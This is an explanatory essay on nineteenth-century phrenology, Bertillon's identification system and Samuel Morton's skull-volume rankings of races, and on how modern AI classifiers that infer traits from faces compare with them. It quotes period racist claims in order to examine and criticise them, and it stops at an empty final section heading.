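# Racial classification by body measurement, and AI systems that infer traits from faces and bodies

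## What it means to infer a person's group or character from the body

Inferring a trait from the body means using physical evidence, such as the shape of the skull or a photograph of the face, to draw a conclusion about a person's race, age, temperament or likely conduct. Nineteenth-century scientists did this with callipers. Samuel Morton in Philadelphia ranked races by the volume of their skulls, and the Italian physician Cesare Lombroso held that born criminals could be recognised by their faces and heads. Later scientists rejected both men's conclusions. Over the past decade, researchers and companies have trained software to draw similar kinds of conclusions from photographs, video and medical scans. Critics regard this as the same practice carried out with a faster instrument. Defenders answer that the software finds real statistical patterns, while the earlier measurements mostly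 did not reveal any.

Three older words keep coming up in this dispute. Physiognomy is the belief that a person's face or outward bodily form reveals character. Phrenology is the nineteenth-century doctrine that bumps on the skull show the strength of separate mental faculties. Craniometry is the systematic measurement of skulls. It does not require any view about the mind, though many people who used it held strong ones.

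Modern critics often stretch these words. Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, apply their title phrase to any software that infers or ranks people's "body composition, protected class status, perceived character, capabilities, and future social outcomes" from physical or behavioural characteristics. They see one sorting logic in all computer vision aimed at people, and they want lawmakers to abolish the practice. A wide net may suit a ban. It is less use for finding out whether a given system works, because an estimate of body fat and a forecast of crime can go wrong for quite different reasons. It helps to keep four tasks apart:

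- identification, or establishing who someone is;
- estimation of a physical quantity, such as age;
- assignment to a social group, such as a race;
- inference of character or conduct.

### Identification: Bertillon's card index

Alphonse Bertillon joined the Paris police as a clerk in 1879. French law punished repeat offenders more heavily, so people under arrest gave false names, and the police had to work out whether they had dealt with them before. The police were arresting about a hundred people a day and had collected more than 100,000 photographs in ten years, but these were of limited help because searching for one face could take over a week.

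London police also had trouble recognizing repeat offenders. A Home Office committee reported in *Best Means Available for Identifying Habitual Criminals* (1894) that 21 officers had spent about 57 hours searching photographs for 27 prisoners and had made seven identifications. Witnesses could also confidently identify the wrong person. After a man named Blake was arrested in a pawnbroker's shop, a constable matched him to a photograph of Henry Steed, who had been convicted in 1881. Three policemen, one of them retired, and a former prison warder who had seen Steed daily all agreed. Steed's record mentioned a fractured leg, but a surgeon found no sign of a fracture on Blake. The case collapsed only when investigators found that Blake had been free while Steed was in prison.

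Bertillon argued in *Identification anthropométrique* (1893) that many bodily features differ from person to person, but the police lacked a way to file and look up records by them. His solution relied on three premises: the adult skeleton hardly changes after about age twenty, skeletons vary a great deal between people, and a trained clerk can measure them on a living person with simple instruments. Clerks took eleven measurements: height, arm span and sitting height; the length and breadth of the head and of the right ear; and the lengths of the left foot, middle finger, little finger and forearm. The rest of the record consisted of a precise verbal description and standardised photographs, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Notation of Scars, Schematic Drawings*.

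Of 120,000 cards, about 90,000 described adult men. Clerks divided these by head length into small, medium and large piles of about 30,000 each. They then divided each pile into thirds by head breadth (10,000 cards), middle finger (3,300), foot (1,100), forearm (under 400) and height (about 130). Sorting by little finger reduced each pile to around 60 cards, and sorting by eye colour reduced it to a dozen. The limits for "medium" head length, 185 to 190 millimetres, were chosen only to make the three piles roughly equal, and nobody took them to indicate a man's character.

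Bertillon estimated that a careful clerk might err by half a millimetre on the head and seven millimetres on height. He held that two records could not describe the same person if they differed by more than four times those amounts. In theory, a difference of three millimetres in head length was enough to rule out a match, though he advised waiting for a second discrepancy. Perfect agreement on every figure was also suspicious, because it suggested that someone had copied an old card. The photograph on the card provided the final confirmation, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Bertillon system*.

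Bertillon claimed nearly 5,000 recognitions without a single false match. He was promoting his own invention, and a false match would come to light only if the prisoner protested and a magistrate took him seriously. His check on missed matches was better. Any officer who later recognised a man whom the index had missed received ten francs, taken from the measurers' pay. The official count was four misses in 1889 and none in 1892, though it left out anyone whom nobody ever recognised. Identification can be checked in this way because there is a fact about who the man is.

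According to Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, Bertillon at first assumed that the measurements were independent, but the English scientist Francis Galton knew that they were correlated. Sorting records three ways by each of two measurements gives nine equal piles if the measurements are independent, but the second sort adds nothing if one measurement determines the other. By 1893 Bertillon had conceded in a footnote that long fingers go with long feet, and he adjusted the limits for the foot accordingly. Galton still thought that the measurements could rarely give more than strong grounds for suspicion, whereas fingerprints gave certainty, and police forces eventually switched to fingerprints.

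Galton also hoped that fingerprints would reveal race. He found essentially the same patterns in every group in his data, according to the Observatory's *How Fingerprints Became a Tool for Both Science and Racial Pseudoscience*. So a bodily mark can identify one person among many thousands and still reveal almost nothing about that person's group.

Bertillon's first two filing keys, head length and head breadth, are also the two measurements in the cephalic index (breadth divided by length, times 100), which anthropologists used to classify races. The tools were similar too. A witness told the Home Office committee that Bertillon's callipers were almost identical to those of the anthropologist Paul Broca, "only much heavier". The same two measurements could therefore help to find a man's card or assign him to a race, depending on the conclusion someone drew from them.

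Face recognition is the modern version of Bertillon's task. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (Da Hora, 2026) traces how one such system reduces a surveillance scene of about two million pixel values to five landmark points, then a small aligned image of the face, and finally a list of 512 numbers. The software compares that list with a stored one and declares a match if the two are close enough. Da Hora calls the list a proxy, meaning something measured in place of what one wants to know. She argues that the harm arises at this stage, before anyone infers character, because institutions come to trust the numbers over the person, who has no way to dispute them. Bertillon's office offers some support for this, since his clerks had orders to report a match to the magistrate without telling the prisoner. Her objection applies however accurate identification becomes, so it differs from the objection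 to reading character in a face.

### Age, race and character

An example of estimation is a supermarket checkout camera that estimates the age of a customer buying wine as 24. The software uses skin and facial proportions, which are imperfect proxies for age because people age at different rates. But anyone who knows the customer's date of birth can calculate how far off the estimate was, and repeating this for many customers can show whether the errors are larger for some people than for others.

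A camera system that tags each passer-by as "Black", "white" or "Asian" performs biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to groups on the basis of body data. European law regulates it under that name. No record can settle whether such a label is right in the way a date of birth can settle someone's age. The same woman might tick *parda* (roughly, brown or mixed) on a Brazilian census form and "Black" on an American one, and neither answer would be a mistake. A developer has to choose a list of groups and who assigns people to them, so the software's accuracy measures how well it agrees with those choices.

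Character is even harder to establish than group membership, because no document or skeleton records it. A developer whose program scores conscientiousness from a recorded job interview needs a stand-in for the right answer, such as the applicant's answers to a questionnaire or a former manager's opinion. Each of these has its own errors, separate from any the program makes in analyzing the video.

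Ranking races by intelligence combined these tasks. A nineteenth-century skull measurer had to assign each skull to a race, estimate its volume, and then treat volume as a measure of intelligence. Even if he estimated the volumes accurately, he could still be wrong to infer intelligence from them and to rank races on that basis.

### How a classifier learns from labels

Most modern systems for these tasks are classifiers, which assign an input such as a photograph to a category, or similar models that return a number. Developers gather examples instead of writing rules by hand, and they give each example a label, which is the category or score that the model learns to reproduce.

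Take an invented case with 5,000 portraits labelled "lawyer" and 5,000 labelled "teacher". A computer turns each portrait into a list of features x₁, x₂ and so on. In the simplest kind of model every feature has a weight. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p that the portrait shows a lawyer. The training program compares p with the label y, which is 1 for a lawyer and 0 for a teacher, and changes each weight by

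Δwⱼ = η (y − p) xⱼ

where η is a small step size. Then it repeats the process many times.

Suppose all the weights in this formula start at zero, so that p is one half for everybody. Added up over the whole collection, the change in each weight is proportional to the gap between that feature's average among the lawyers and its average among the teachers. If law firms photograph their staff against white backdrops and schools use classrooms, background brightness might average 0.8 for lawyers and 0.5 for teachers, while jaw width averages 0.51 and 0.50. The weight on brightness then grows thirty times as fast as the weight on jaw width. Much of the trouble arises because the formula has no term for whether a feature belongs to the face, or for why it differs between the groups. Current neural networks build their own features from the pixels, but they are trained by the same sort of correction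 and can pick up cues much fainter than a white backdrop.

The backdrop here is a confound, a third factor that produces a correlation between the measurement and the label. Developers usually test a finished model on portraits held back from training, but this will not expose the confound because those portraits come from the same law firms and schools, with the same walls in the background. A better test would use photographs of new lawyers and teachers taken in one room. Even then, the model might tell them apart by their suits and haircuts, which do differ between the professions but have nothing to do with bone structure.

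Labels can mislead even when the pictures themselves have no flaws. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. If a lender asks strangers to rate faces for trustworthiness and trains a model on the average ratings, the model might reproduce those ratings almost perfectly. But it would predict how trustworthy a face looks to strangers, and the lender would still need repayment records to learn whether people who look trustworthy pay their debts.

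Researchers often report performance as an AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model meant to identify lawyers gives three lawyers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two teachers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The lawyer has the higher score in five of the six lawyer-teacher pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

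A model with a good AUC can still lead to very poor decisions, because AUC doesn't account for the base rate, which is how common the trait is in the population being judged. For example, a model with an AUC of around 0.88 might correctly flag 80 per cent of the people who have a trait and wrongly flag 20 per cent of those who don't. If one person in a hundred has the trait, then among 10,000 people the model flags 80 correctly and 1,980 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in 25 is right. That might be acceptable for choosing whom to invite to a free check-up, but it would be indefensible as a basis for an arrest.

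### Four questions for any such system

These apply to a drawer of skulls as much as to a neural network.

1. Are the measurements accurate? Two clerks with one skull, or two photographs of one face, ought to yield nearly the same numbers.
2. Does the label measure what its name says?
3. What produces the correlation? It might come from the body, from how people dress and groom themselves, or from how somebody assembled the collection.
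4. Is the output fit for the decision it informs, given how common the trait is and what a mistake costs the person on the receiving end?

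## Phrenology and the reading of character from the skull

About eighty years before Bertillon's clerks measured heads to establish who a man was, phrenologists were feeling heads to find out what he was like. Franz Joseph Gall, a German physician, traced his theory back to his schooldays. One classmate wrote a beautiful hand, another was quick at arithmetic, and a third picked up natural history with ease. Gall came to think that talents this distinct must have separate causes in the brain. With his colleague Johann Spurzheim he worked this up into a doctrine that runs in five steps:

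1. The mind consists of separate faculties. Gall counted 27, among them parental love, cunning, musical talent and an instinct for murder.
2. Each faculty has its own organ, a distinct region of the brain.
3. A larger organ produces a stronger faculty.
4. A child's skull is soft enough to yield as the brain grows, so a large organ pushes out the bone above it.
5. An examiner can therefore judge the strength of each faculty from the bumps and hollows on the outside of the head.

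George Combe, an Edinburgh lawyer who became phrenology's best-selling author, marked more than thirty organs on a bust in his 1835 textbook. He sorted them into propensities such as Combativeness, sentiments such as Hope, and intellectual faculties such as Number and Comparison. The Edgar Allan Poe Society of Baltimore has transcribed the bust's labels.

Phrenology depended on all five steps being true. Even if the brain has specialised regions, nobody can read them from outside unless they also shape the skull.

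### How a practitioner examined a head

According to *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* (Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi, 2018), examiners mostly used their fingertips, though some also used a tape measure or callipers. The examiner felt each region of the skull, judged whether it stood out, and looked up the corresponding faculty on a chart or a marked china head.

Phrenologists relied on stereotypes to make their charts. They located the organ of Amativeness, or sexual feeling, by probing the heads of recent widows and of young women they considered "emotional". For Combativeness, they looked for flat places on the skulls of "Hindoos and Ceylonese", whom they assumed to be peaceable. In machine learning terms, these stereotypes were the labels, so a phrenologist who later examined a Ceylonese skull and judged its owner peaceable was only repeating the original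 assumption.

Phrenologists could explain away a head that did not fit a person's character by appealing to the person's "temperament" or an organ's "activity", neither of which anyone could observe. A violent man with a prominent organ of Destructiveness counted as proof. If a gentle man had the same bump, the phrenologist could say that a sluggish temperament kept the organ quiet. If a violent man's skull was flat there, the phrenologist could say that his organ was small but unusually active. Sir William Hamilton, an Edinburgh philosopher who attacked phrenology in the 1820s, gave the best account of this in a lecture that the historian van Wyhe reprints in *Hamilton on Phrenology*.

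Hamilton's evidence against phrenology came from the frontal sinuses, hollows above the eyes between the skull's inner and outer layers of bone. He inspected several hundred skulls, found sinuses in all of them, and saw that nobody could judge their size from outside. A bump in the bone there need not follow the shape of the brain, yet phrenologists had placed sixteen organs wholly or partly over this region and had reported for decades that the bumps matched people's characters. Hamilton compared phrenology to a leaden rule, which bends to fit whatever it is laid against. Finding matches over the sinuses damaged phrenology more than a failed prediction would have, because it meant that the matches reported elsewhere on the head were not evidence either.

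The map of organs also changed. In a letter of 1798 Gall admitted that he had not yet found organs for Comparison and Causality, two faculties he had taken from German philosophy. By 1800 a pupil's book gave locations for both. Some of the early organs lay deep inside the brain, until a critic at Göttingen asked how Gall knew that a prominent outer organ was not being pushed out by a large one underneath. Gall then dropped the deep organs and extended all the others to the surface. Hamilton was hostile to phrenology, and van Wyhe thinks he attacked it partly to advance his own career, but the letter and the books he cited were in print for anyone to check.

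### From persons to peoples

Combe believed that skulls were best studied side by side, to make out the "mental characters of the respective tribes". He wrote a 23-page appendix to Samuel Morton's skull atlas, *Crania Americana* (1839). The New York Public Library's record of the atlas gives the appendix's subject as the "natural talents and dispositions of nations" and the development of their brains. In *The fault in his seeds*, Mitchell (2018) found from Morton's notes that Combe also lent Morton skulls from his own travelling collection, including a Swiss, a Lowland Scot and four Inuit. A table in the atlas gives figures for Hope, Firmness, Veneration and other traits for each of about a hundred skulls, nearly all of them Native American.

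Phrenology's character labels were less reliable for nations than for individuals. An examiner could ask a man's friends what he was like, but took the character of a whole people from what Europeans and white Americans already believed about it. In 1839, while the United States was fighting the Seminole in Florida, Combe wrote that Native Americans were "indomitable, ferocious savages". If a skull didn't fit that description, he could easily explain the mismatch by temperament or activity.

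The historian Poskett's *Phrenology, Correspondence, and the Global Politics of Reform, 1815-1848* reconstructs an exchange about slavery between Charles Caldwell and George Combe. Caldwell, a Kentucky slaveholder who lectured on phrenology in New Orleans every spring, argued in a letter that large "animal organs" towards the back of the head made Africans unfit for freedom, and that they "must have a master". Combe, who opposed slavery, wrote in the margin that he too considered Africans inferior to whites, "but this is not the question". He thought their heads showed them to be mild and docile. White southerners feared a massacre if slavery ended, and Combe answered that the same qualities that made people submit to slavery would keep them peaceful once free.

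Antislavery phrenologists also applied phrenology to slaveholders. A writer in Edinburgh's *Phrenological Journal* argued in the early 1830s that, given the average person's faculties, many slaveholders were bound to overwork their slaves and punish them cruelly. When the former president John Quincy Adams said that abolishing slavery in the District of Columbia would be unconstitutional, Combe, who had never met Adams but had seen a bust of him, blamed a deficient organ of Conscientiousness.

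Abolitionists who accepted phrenology disagreed about Liberia, the colony to which the American Colonization Society sent freed slaves. Lucretia Mott, a Philadelphia Quaker, admired Combe's work and had a phrenologist read her children's heads, but she tried in vain to talk Combe out of supporting the colony. The *Phrenological Journal* had backed the scheme, arguing that a superior and an inferior race harmed each other by living together.

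Poskett warns against tying *Crania Americana* too closely to slavery. Most of its European readers were abolitionists, he told the University of Cambridge, and southern slave owners took up Morton's ideas in earnest only later. Phrenology gave both Caldwell and Combe a way to treat African inferiority as an observed fact. They agreed about the skulls but disagreed about what followed from them, so more accurate measurement would not have settled their quarrel.

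### The tests

Hamilton saw that phrenologists could fit their theory to any head, so he tested their general claims instead of individual cases. They said the organ of Veneration, at the top of the head, was larger in women, who were supposedly more religious. Hamilton compared nearly two hundred skulls of each sex and found that the women's skulls were lower there. He also compared the murderers' skulls in Edinburgh's anatomical museum with about two hundred ordinary ones. The murderers had smaller organs of Destructiveness than average and larger moral and intellectual organs.

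The phrenologists were proudest of their claim that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, governed sexual appetite. They said it was smaller, relative to the rest of the brain, in females than in males. Hamilton's tables covered more than 1,000 brains from over fifty species, and in humans he found the reverse, with a ratio of about 1 to 7.6 in women and 1 to 8.4 in men. His weighings counted against Gall's theory, although his own conclusion that the cerebellum served nutrition was no better.

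If each mental faculty had its own organ in the brain, as phrenologists claimed, damage to one part should remove one ability and spare the others. The French physician Jean Pierre Flourens tested this by damaging the brains of living rabbits and pigeons, and concluded that mental functions are spread throughout the brain. The philosopher Catherine Stinson, in an essay republished by The Next Web as *What facial recognition and the racist pseudoscience of phrenology have in common* (2021), calls this the most influential empirical criticism of phrenology. She adds that later scientists discredited his results.

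From 1861, Paul Broca and then Carl Wernicke studied patients with brain damage and traced losses of language to regions roughly around the ear. Phrenologists had put the organ of Language below the eye. Gall was right that the brain has specialised parts, though he was mistaken about their locations. Flourens had rejected Gall's map, but his reason for doing so did not hold up.

Parker Jones and colleagues at Oxford were the first to test the bumps on a large scale. They used MRI scans of 5,724 volunteers aged 45 to 78 from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Software extracted the outer surface of each head and calculated its curvature at 40,962 points. The researchers matched 23 of Gall's faculties to questionnaire answers and test scores, using the number of lifetime sexual partners for Amativeness, beef-eating for Destructiveness, and the number of cars in the household for Acquisitiveness.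 They later dropped about half of the 23, mostly those matched to occupations such as poet or lawyer, because too few volunteers had those jobs.

With that many points on the scalp, about 2,000 would pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold for any given faculty by chance. The researchers corrected for this and found no significant effects, so they suggested that an accurate phrenological bust would be blank.

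The researchers admitted that their proxies were partly a joke. Someone who eats a lot of steak may be gentle, and finding no link with a bad proxy doesn't rule out a link with a good one. But they also ran a test that didn't depend on the proxies, comparing the curvature of each patch of scalp with the amount of folded brain surface beneath it. They found that the brain explained very little of the scalp's shape. This contradicts the fourth step of the doctrine, so an examiner can't feel the faculties through the skull, whatever they are.

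### Why phrenology kept selling

Scholars scorned phrenology early on, but this did little harm to sales of books about it. In 1815 a reviewer called it "a piece of thorough quackery from beginning to end". Hamilton read his findings to the Royal Society of Edinburgh in 1825 and 1826, and in 1836 he won the University of Edinburgh's chair of logic over Combe. Two years later Combe began a long tour of North America. A lecture in Philadelphia drew doctors, scholars and working people, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia. Combe's book *The Constitution of Man* (1828) had sold more than 300,000 copies by 1900, compared with about 50,000 for Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and a Japanese edition of Combe's book came out as late as 1918.

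Phrenology appealed to people partly because they could act on a reading. Combe taught that people could strengthen an organ by exercising it, like a muscle, so a customer who learned that her Cautiousness was small could work on it. The theory also suited many kinds of reformers because it offered one account of character for schools, prisons and politics. Its British supporters ranged from Tory clergymen to the radical William Lovett, who read Combe in Warwick Gaol.

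Phrenology was also a business. The brothers Orson and Lorenzo Fowler published a self-instruction manual with more than a hundred engravings and a chart for the owner's character, and Orson edited a phrenological journal in New York. By 1931 a customer could sit under a "psychograph", a machine that measured the head automatically. The historian Courtney Thompson, in Psychiatry at the Margins' *Mixed Bag #18*, recommends research showing that customers helped to shape phrenology and keep it going. Their role helps explain why it lasted so long. Hamilton's audience wanted to know whether the theory was true, but paying customers wanted readings that sounded like them, which phrenologists could always produce by citing temperament and activity.

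Combe used phrenology's popularity as evidence that it was true. He asked a critic how a false science could have spread so fast across Europe, Asia and America, and answered that "nothing but the force of truth" could explain it.

### Is face-reading software phrenology?

Critics of software that infers character from faces often call it phrenology. Stinson thinks the insult explains very little, because it could mean that the software doesn't work or that using it would be wrong even if it did. These complaints call for different responses. She also thinks history doesn't help to separate them, because phrenology's opponents had reasons that few people now share. They thought that dividing the mind among organs was heresy, and they relied on the work of the physiologist Flourens, but they didn't see judging people by their heads as a serious moral problem.

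Hamilton's case partly supports Stinson's view. According to a magazine report of his December 1825 paper, he warned that phrenology led to "Fatalism, Materialism, and Atheism" and did not discuss Combe's racial rankings. But his objections about the sinuses and temperament would persuade a scientist today, so the old criticism was less obsolete than Stinson suggests.

She argues that past failures to find criminal features in faces, and the harm to people whom the police already watch too closely, make it hard to justify trying again out of curiosity. She wants critics to name that harm. *Algorithms Associating Appearance and Criminality Have a Dark Past*, Bunk's excerpt from her essay, calls phrenology analogies "a dead-end" in its subtitle, which is stronger than anything she wrote in the essay itself.

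Most people who defend comparing this software to phrenology have a broader likeness in mind, and some made their case before Stinson's essay appeared in 2020. A critic quoted by the New Statesman (2019) saw the same habit of simplifying people until a machine can compute with them, and said that this "harks back" to nineteenth-century skull measurement. Real Life's *Controlled Measures* goes further, arguing that phrenology and physiognomy never really went away. Stark and Hutson's idea of a single sorting logic is similar. On this view, sorting people by their bodies is itself objectionable, so it hardly matters that the software has no theory of brain organs. This is a coherent answer to Stinson, but it gives up the claim that phrenology's scientific failure counts against the software.

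AI classifiers do differ scientifically from phrenology. A developer can test a classifier on photographs that were not used to train it and count the mistakes, a kind of test that phrenologists avoided. A classifier may also find a real correlation. Parker Jones and colleagues point out that good childhood nutrition might both raise intelligence scores and enlarge the skull. Head shape would then predict the scores even though no organ of intellect was pressing on the bone.

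Physiognomy is a better name than phrenology for software that infers character from faces. *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, an essay on machine learning and scientific racism summarised on a University of Notre Dame page of the same name, uses that term. Physiognomists inferred character directly from the face, as the software does, so the evidence from Broca's patients and the Biobank scans doesn't count against either. The developer still has to explain who decided which faces in the training set belonged to trustworthy or dangerous people, and on what grounds. Phrenologists had no good answer to that question when they looked for Combativeness on the skulls of "Hindoos".

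## Samuel Morton's skull measurements and his ranking of races

Samuel Morton, whose atlas carried Combe's appendix, measured cranial capacity, the volume of the braincase, as a stand-in for brain size. Unlike phrenological examination, this did not depend on an examiner's sense of touch. He began collecting skulls in 1830, when he was due to lecture on those of the five races and could not buy or borrow a Mongolian or Malay one. After that he relied heavily on doctors, travellers and a consul in Cairo, who sent him skulls from battlefields, caves and tombs. In the preface to *Crania Americana*, he asked readers to send him more, from "all nations".

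### Seed, shot and five averages

Morton's friend John Phillips devised the method for measuring skull volume. *Theories of Race* describes how he and Morton filled the braincase with white pepper seed, poured the seed into a graduated cylinder and read off the volume in cubic inches. But pepper seeds are light, uneven in size and easy to compress, so a skull could hold more or less depending on how hard someone shook it. By 1841 Morton knew the seed figures were unreliable, so he started again with lead shot an eighth of an inch across, and this time he did all the measuring himself. In *Observations on the Size of the Brain in Various Races and Families* (1849), he claimed that repeated measurements of a skull of a hundred cubic inches would never vary by as much as one cubic inch.

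He took his five races from the German anatomist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, and admitted that the system was "obviously imperfect". These are the averages he published, in cubic inches:

| Race | Skulls, 1839 | Average with seed, 1839 | Average with shot, 1849 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 52 | 87 | none given (Teutonic family: 92) |
| Mongolian | 10 | 83 | 82 (six Chinese skulls) |
| Malay | 18 | 81 | 85 |
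| American | 147 | 80 | 79 |
| Ethiopian, later "Negro" | 29 | 78 | 83 |

Morton's 1849 average of 92 cubic inches covers only 30 Germans, English and Anglo-Americans, though later writers often quote it as his average for all Caucasians. He declined to calculate an overall Caucasian average because he had so many small skulls from India and Egypt, which averaged 80. He guessed that if the Caucasian and "Negro" groups both contained small-skulled peoples in fair proportion, the Caucasian average would fall to about 87 and the "Negro" one to 78 "at most, perhaps even to 75", a difference of at least nine cubic inches.

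His own table does not support this. When pooled, the 171 skulls he listed as Caucasian, ancient and modern, average about 83 cubic inches, and the 85 in his Negro group average about 82. About three in five of his Caucasian skulls came from the small-skulled peoples he named. If the Negro group had the same share of small skulls, its average would fall to 78, as he said, but the Caucasian average would still be 83, so the gap would be five cubic inches, not nine. The figure of 75 was the average of the "Hottentots" and Australians alone.

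Morton's table fit poorly with the idea that peoples with bigger brains were more intelligent. Africans had larger skulls on average than the ancient Egyptians, whose country Morton called the cradle of the arts and sciences. The tribes he called "barbarous" averaged 84 cubic inches, compared with 75 for the Peruvians. Morton listed these results but did not try to explain them.

Some modern anthropologists doubt that Morton thought skull volume measured intelligence, and one has called the 1839 table of capacities almost an afterthought. But Morton wrote that he had long accepted the phrenologists' principle that the brain is the organ of the mind. In the opening essay of *Crania Americana*, he also described each race's mental character, and his descriptions roughly follow the average capacities printed at the back. He wrote that Caucasians attain "the highest intellectual endowments",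 Native Americans are "slow in acquiring knowledge", and the Negro is "joyous, flexible, and indolent". He drew these judgements from travellers and historians. Nobody had tested the people whose skulls he owned, and he knew nothing else about most of them.

### Who used the ranking

Morton came to believe that the races had separate origins, a view called polygenism. In *Crania Aegyptiaca* (1844), he argued that racial differences, including skull size, could not change over time. On the last page, he remarked that Africans had been "servants and slaves" in ancient Egypt too. According to Mitchell, he made no comment on American slavery, but his readers could draw the connection themselves.

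Towards the end of his life, Morton corresponded with John Calhoun, the South Carolina politician and defender of slavery, and sent him his major works. Scientific American's *Defending Stephen Jay Gould's Crusade against Biological Determinism* recounts that when Morton died in 1851, a medical journal in Charleston told southerners to "consider him our benefactor" because, it claimed, he had shown that the Negro belonged to an inferior race. A group of writers calling themselves the American School of Ethnology claimed him as their founder and promoted his ideas through the Civil War. Darwin's theory then made the idea that races were created separately obsolete, and most people forgot about Morton.

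### Gould's charge

Stephen Jay Gould, a Harvard palaeontologist, drew new attention to Morton with a 1978 article in *Science*, and repeated his argument in his bestseller *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). Gould thought Morton was an honest man who had fooled himself, not a fraud, and praised him for publishing so much of his data.

One of Gould's arguments relied on Morton's switch from seed to lead shot. Gould calculated that the average volume rose by 5.4 cubic inches for African skulls, 2.2 for Native American ones and 1.8 for Caucasian ones. If seed simply gave low readings, all three averages should have risen by about the same amount. Gould therefore suspected that Morton had unconsciously filled African skulls lightly and packed the seed into Caucasian ones with his thumb. Lead shot doesn't compress, so this bias would have disappeared once Morton used it.

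Gould's analysis was limited because in 1839 Morton had published individual seed measurements only for the Native American skulls. For the other races Morton gave an average, a maximum and a minimum, so Gould had to guess from later catalogues which skulls had been included.

For *The Mismeasure of Science* (2011), Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls whose capacity Morton had published. They found that he was clearly wrong on seven, and that those errors did not favour whites. In the largest error, Morton overstated the capacity of an Egyptian skull he considered "Negro" by 12 per cent.

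Lewis and colleagues also found several mistakes in Gould's work. Gould had written that Morton never calculated averages for individual Native American peoples, some of whom had larger skulls than Anglo-Americans. Morton had printed such averages at least twelve times in the book Gould was criticising. In his own recalculation, which made the races come out nearly equal, Gould left out 34 Native American skulls because they came from small samples. Even by that rule, he was wrong to exclude six small skulls. Lewis and colleagues concluded that Gould was probably a better example of bias than Morton.

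Weisberg and Paul (2016) pointed out in *Morton, Gould, and Bias* that the remeasurement had not refuted Gould, although newspapers reported that it had. It confirmed the shot figures, which Gould had always accepted and had used to show that the seed figures were wrong. Weisberg had already conceded in *Remeasuring man* (2014) that Gould made errors and overstated his case, but he thought the evidence of mismeasurement with seed still stood. Lewis and colleagues answered Gould separately on the seed figures, which looked to them like careless measuring by an assistant because the measurements of individual Native American skulls had changed by anything from −10 to +12 cubic inches between the two methods.

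In *Gould on Morton, Redux*, Kaplan, Pigliucci and Banta (2015) tested whether carelessness alone could explain the rise Gould found in the average capacity of Morton's African skulls when Morton switched from seed to lead shot. They repeatedly drew 18 skulls at random from the Native American skulls that Morton had measured with both. The average rose by more than five cubic inches in far less than 1 per cent of the draws, so random error in a small sample is a poor explanation for Gould's figure. However, Morton had measured every skull in this test twice, which he had not done for every African skull.

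### The borrowed skulls

Gould compared the seed average of 29 African skulls with the shot average of only 18. For Caucasians, he compared 49 with 19. Morton had apparently borrowed most of the other skulls from friends in 1839 and never measured them again. If the borrowed skulls were smaller or larger than the ones he kept, leaving them out would change the average even if the seed measurements were accurate.

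Mitchell found handwritten capacities for at least 51 skulls beside the printed entries in Morton's own copy of his 1840 catalogue. Gould never saw these measurements. They differ from the later shot figures and include two skulls that Combe took away with him, so Morton must have made them with seed. They allowed the first comparison of seed and shot measurements for the same non-American skulls. From seed to shot, the average capacity rose by 1.9 cubic inches for five African skulls and 3.4 for 22 Caucasian ones. If Morton had underfilled the African skulls with seed, their average should have risen more.

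Mitchell's corrections make it possible to work out how different the missing skulls would have to be to produce Gould's numbers:

| | African | Caucasian |
|---|---|---|
| Seed average of the whole 1839 sample | 78 | 87 |
| Gould's rise | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Implied shot average of the remeasured skulls | 83.4 | 88.8 |
| Mitchell's rise on the same skulls | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Implied seed average of the remeasured skulls | 81.5 | 85.4 |
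| Implied seed average of the skulls not remeasured | 72 (11 skulls) | 88 (30 skulls) |

The Caucasian column is easy to believe, because the borrowed skulls need only have been two or three cubic inches larger on average than the ones Morton kept. The African column is harder to believe, because the missing eleven skulls would have to average about nine cubic inches less than the other eighteen. Gould considered this and thought it would take heroic assumptions. It isn't impossible, because Morton counted "Hottentots" and Australians as Ethiopian and their skulls were small, but nobody knows which skulls the eleven were.

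On balance, the notes are evidence against Gould's charge. The largest rise for any of the five African skulls was 4 cubic inches, less than the 5.4 that he took to be the average. Five skulls is a very small sample, though, and Mitchell allows that the charge could still be true of the seed measurements that remain lost. Phillips also did some of the measuring, so any bias may have been partly his.

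### Tiedemann's nearly identical data

Friedrich Tiedemann, a German anatomist, published the first comparison of this kind in 1836, three years before Morton. He filled 248 skulls with millet seed and weighed the seed. Tiedemann never averaged his results by race, but Mitchell did and got 39.6 ounces for Caucasians, 39.2 for Native Americans, 38.6 for Malays, 38.4 for Mongolians and 37.2 for Africans. Caucasians had the highest average and Africans the lowest, as in Morton's atlas.

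Tiedemann compared the ranges of his measurements, which ran from 25 to 54 ounces for African skulls and from 28 to 57 for Caucasian ones. Many Africans therefore had larger braincases than many Europeans. He concluded that neither anatomy nor physiology justified ranking Africans below Europeans in mind or morals, and ended by condemning the slave trade. In 1837 he nearly doubled the sample and held to his conclusion. Phrenologists were not persuaded. Andrew Combe, George's brother, attacked him in the *Phrenological Journal* the following year, and critics calculated averages from his figures to use against him.

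Neither Morton nor Tiedemann explained why his statistic was the right one. Tiedemann's reasoning has a gap too, because two groups can overlap a great deal and still differ on average. But you can infer almost nothing about a particular person from an average difference of two ounces when the spread inside each group is about thirty. Nor could you infer anything about intelligence unless somebody had shown that volume measured it. Penn Today's *A new take on the 19th-century skull collection of Samuel Morton* reports Mitchell's view that both men took a bigger brain to be a better one. They also shared most of their numbers, but took opposite sides on slavery.

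Asher (2024), in *Could 19th-Century Authors Have Noticed Bergmann's "Rule" in Humans?*, reanalyzed the skulls for which Morton and Tiedemann had recorded a usable place of origin. Europeans had significantly larger skulls than sub-Saharan Africans in Tiedemann's data but not in Morton's, which included only 37 Europeans and 21 sub-Saharan Africans. Although Morton is famous for ranking the races, these skulls gave him hardly any evidence of a difference, and less than Tiedemann, an egalitarian, had.

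### What the collection could show

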